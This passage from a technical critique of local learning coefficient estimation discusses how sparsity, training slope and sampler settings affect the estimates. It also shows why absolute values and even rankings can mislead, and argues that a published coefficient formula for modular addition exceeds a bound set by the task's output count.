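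The critique's case against relying on a single run is good, but its test of sparsity is less convincing. A network that learns only two features has still learned something, and this can change how many directions affect the loss. Inputs are also active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3, compared with 30% at 0.7. This alone could make the loss about 2.3 times as sensitive to the weights that handle a given feature, and under a strong pull the estimate would grow in proportion. The factor of three may therefore come largely from comparing absolute values across two different datasets.

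Another possible explanation for the timing result is that the loss is probably still falling quickly at step 700, and a steep slope can keep the estimator from detecting a rise in curvature. A late jump from a plateau is closer to the conditions under which the estimator works. The evidence for the late jump comes from only about five clear runs of a tiny network.

In earlier work on transformers, Wang and colleagues found that the curves for single attention heads fell into groups that matched the heads' functions, and disabling heads supported one of the differences. This is better evidence that the estimates are linked to internal structure than a change in the estimate for the whole network, where many changes can overlap. It shows that the estimates can help distinguish components researchers are already studying, but it doesn't show that every rise marks a new circuit.

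### Rankings and absolute values

Most of these results depend only on which network has the higher estimate under fixed sampler settings. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates this way for networks whose true coefficients are unknown.

The absolute values in large networks are not credible as learning coefficients. Estimates for Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters are all in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the problems with current practice. They add that the inverse temperature recommended by theory does not give stable estimates in these models. The estimates of about 1,000 for the MNIST network with 1.9 million parameters also depend heavily on the sampler's settings. At the settings used, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.02 to contribute half its full value.

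A formula for the true coefficient can itself be wrong. Cullen and colleagues derive a coefficient of K·(3p − 1)/2 for a generalising network with K hidden neurons trained on addition modulo p. For their main network, with K = 1,024 and p = 53, this gives 80,896. The formula takes half the number of independent ways the network's function can change. But the task has only 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so at most 148,877 outputs can change independently. Half of that is about 74,400, so the formula must be too high for this network on this task. Their test of whether the coefficient grows linearly with K and p could not reveal the error.

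*Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC to determine which of several algorithms with equal loss the Bayesian posterior favours. The order of the coefficients is enough for this if the losses are exactly equal, but the coefficients' absolute values matter if the losses differ. With a million samples, a coefficient lower by 10 offsets a loss higher by only 0.00014. An estimator that doubled every coefficient would preserve their order but could still predict the wrong solution.

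The estimates can also rank networks in the wrong order, even at exact minima and with identical settings. Suppose network A has ten directions with curvature 1, network B has four with curvature 100, and all other directions are flat. Their true coefficients are 5 and 2. At nβ = 21.7 and γ = 1, the quadratic formula gives 4.8 and 2.0, in the right order. At γ = 100 it gives 0.9 and 1.9, so B appears more complex. The larger γ greatly lowers A's estimate because A's curvature is small, but it barely changes B's.

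Some rankings have stayed the same when the method changed. Hoogland and colleagues got the same ordering of checkpoints whether they calculated the estimates from the loss or from a likelihood. Cai measured the corrected loss variance in five MNIST runs while varying the width of the pull, and the early fall and later rise appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of run and width. These results are encouraging for comparisons within a training run, although a reproducible rise could still come from the slope.
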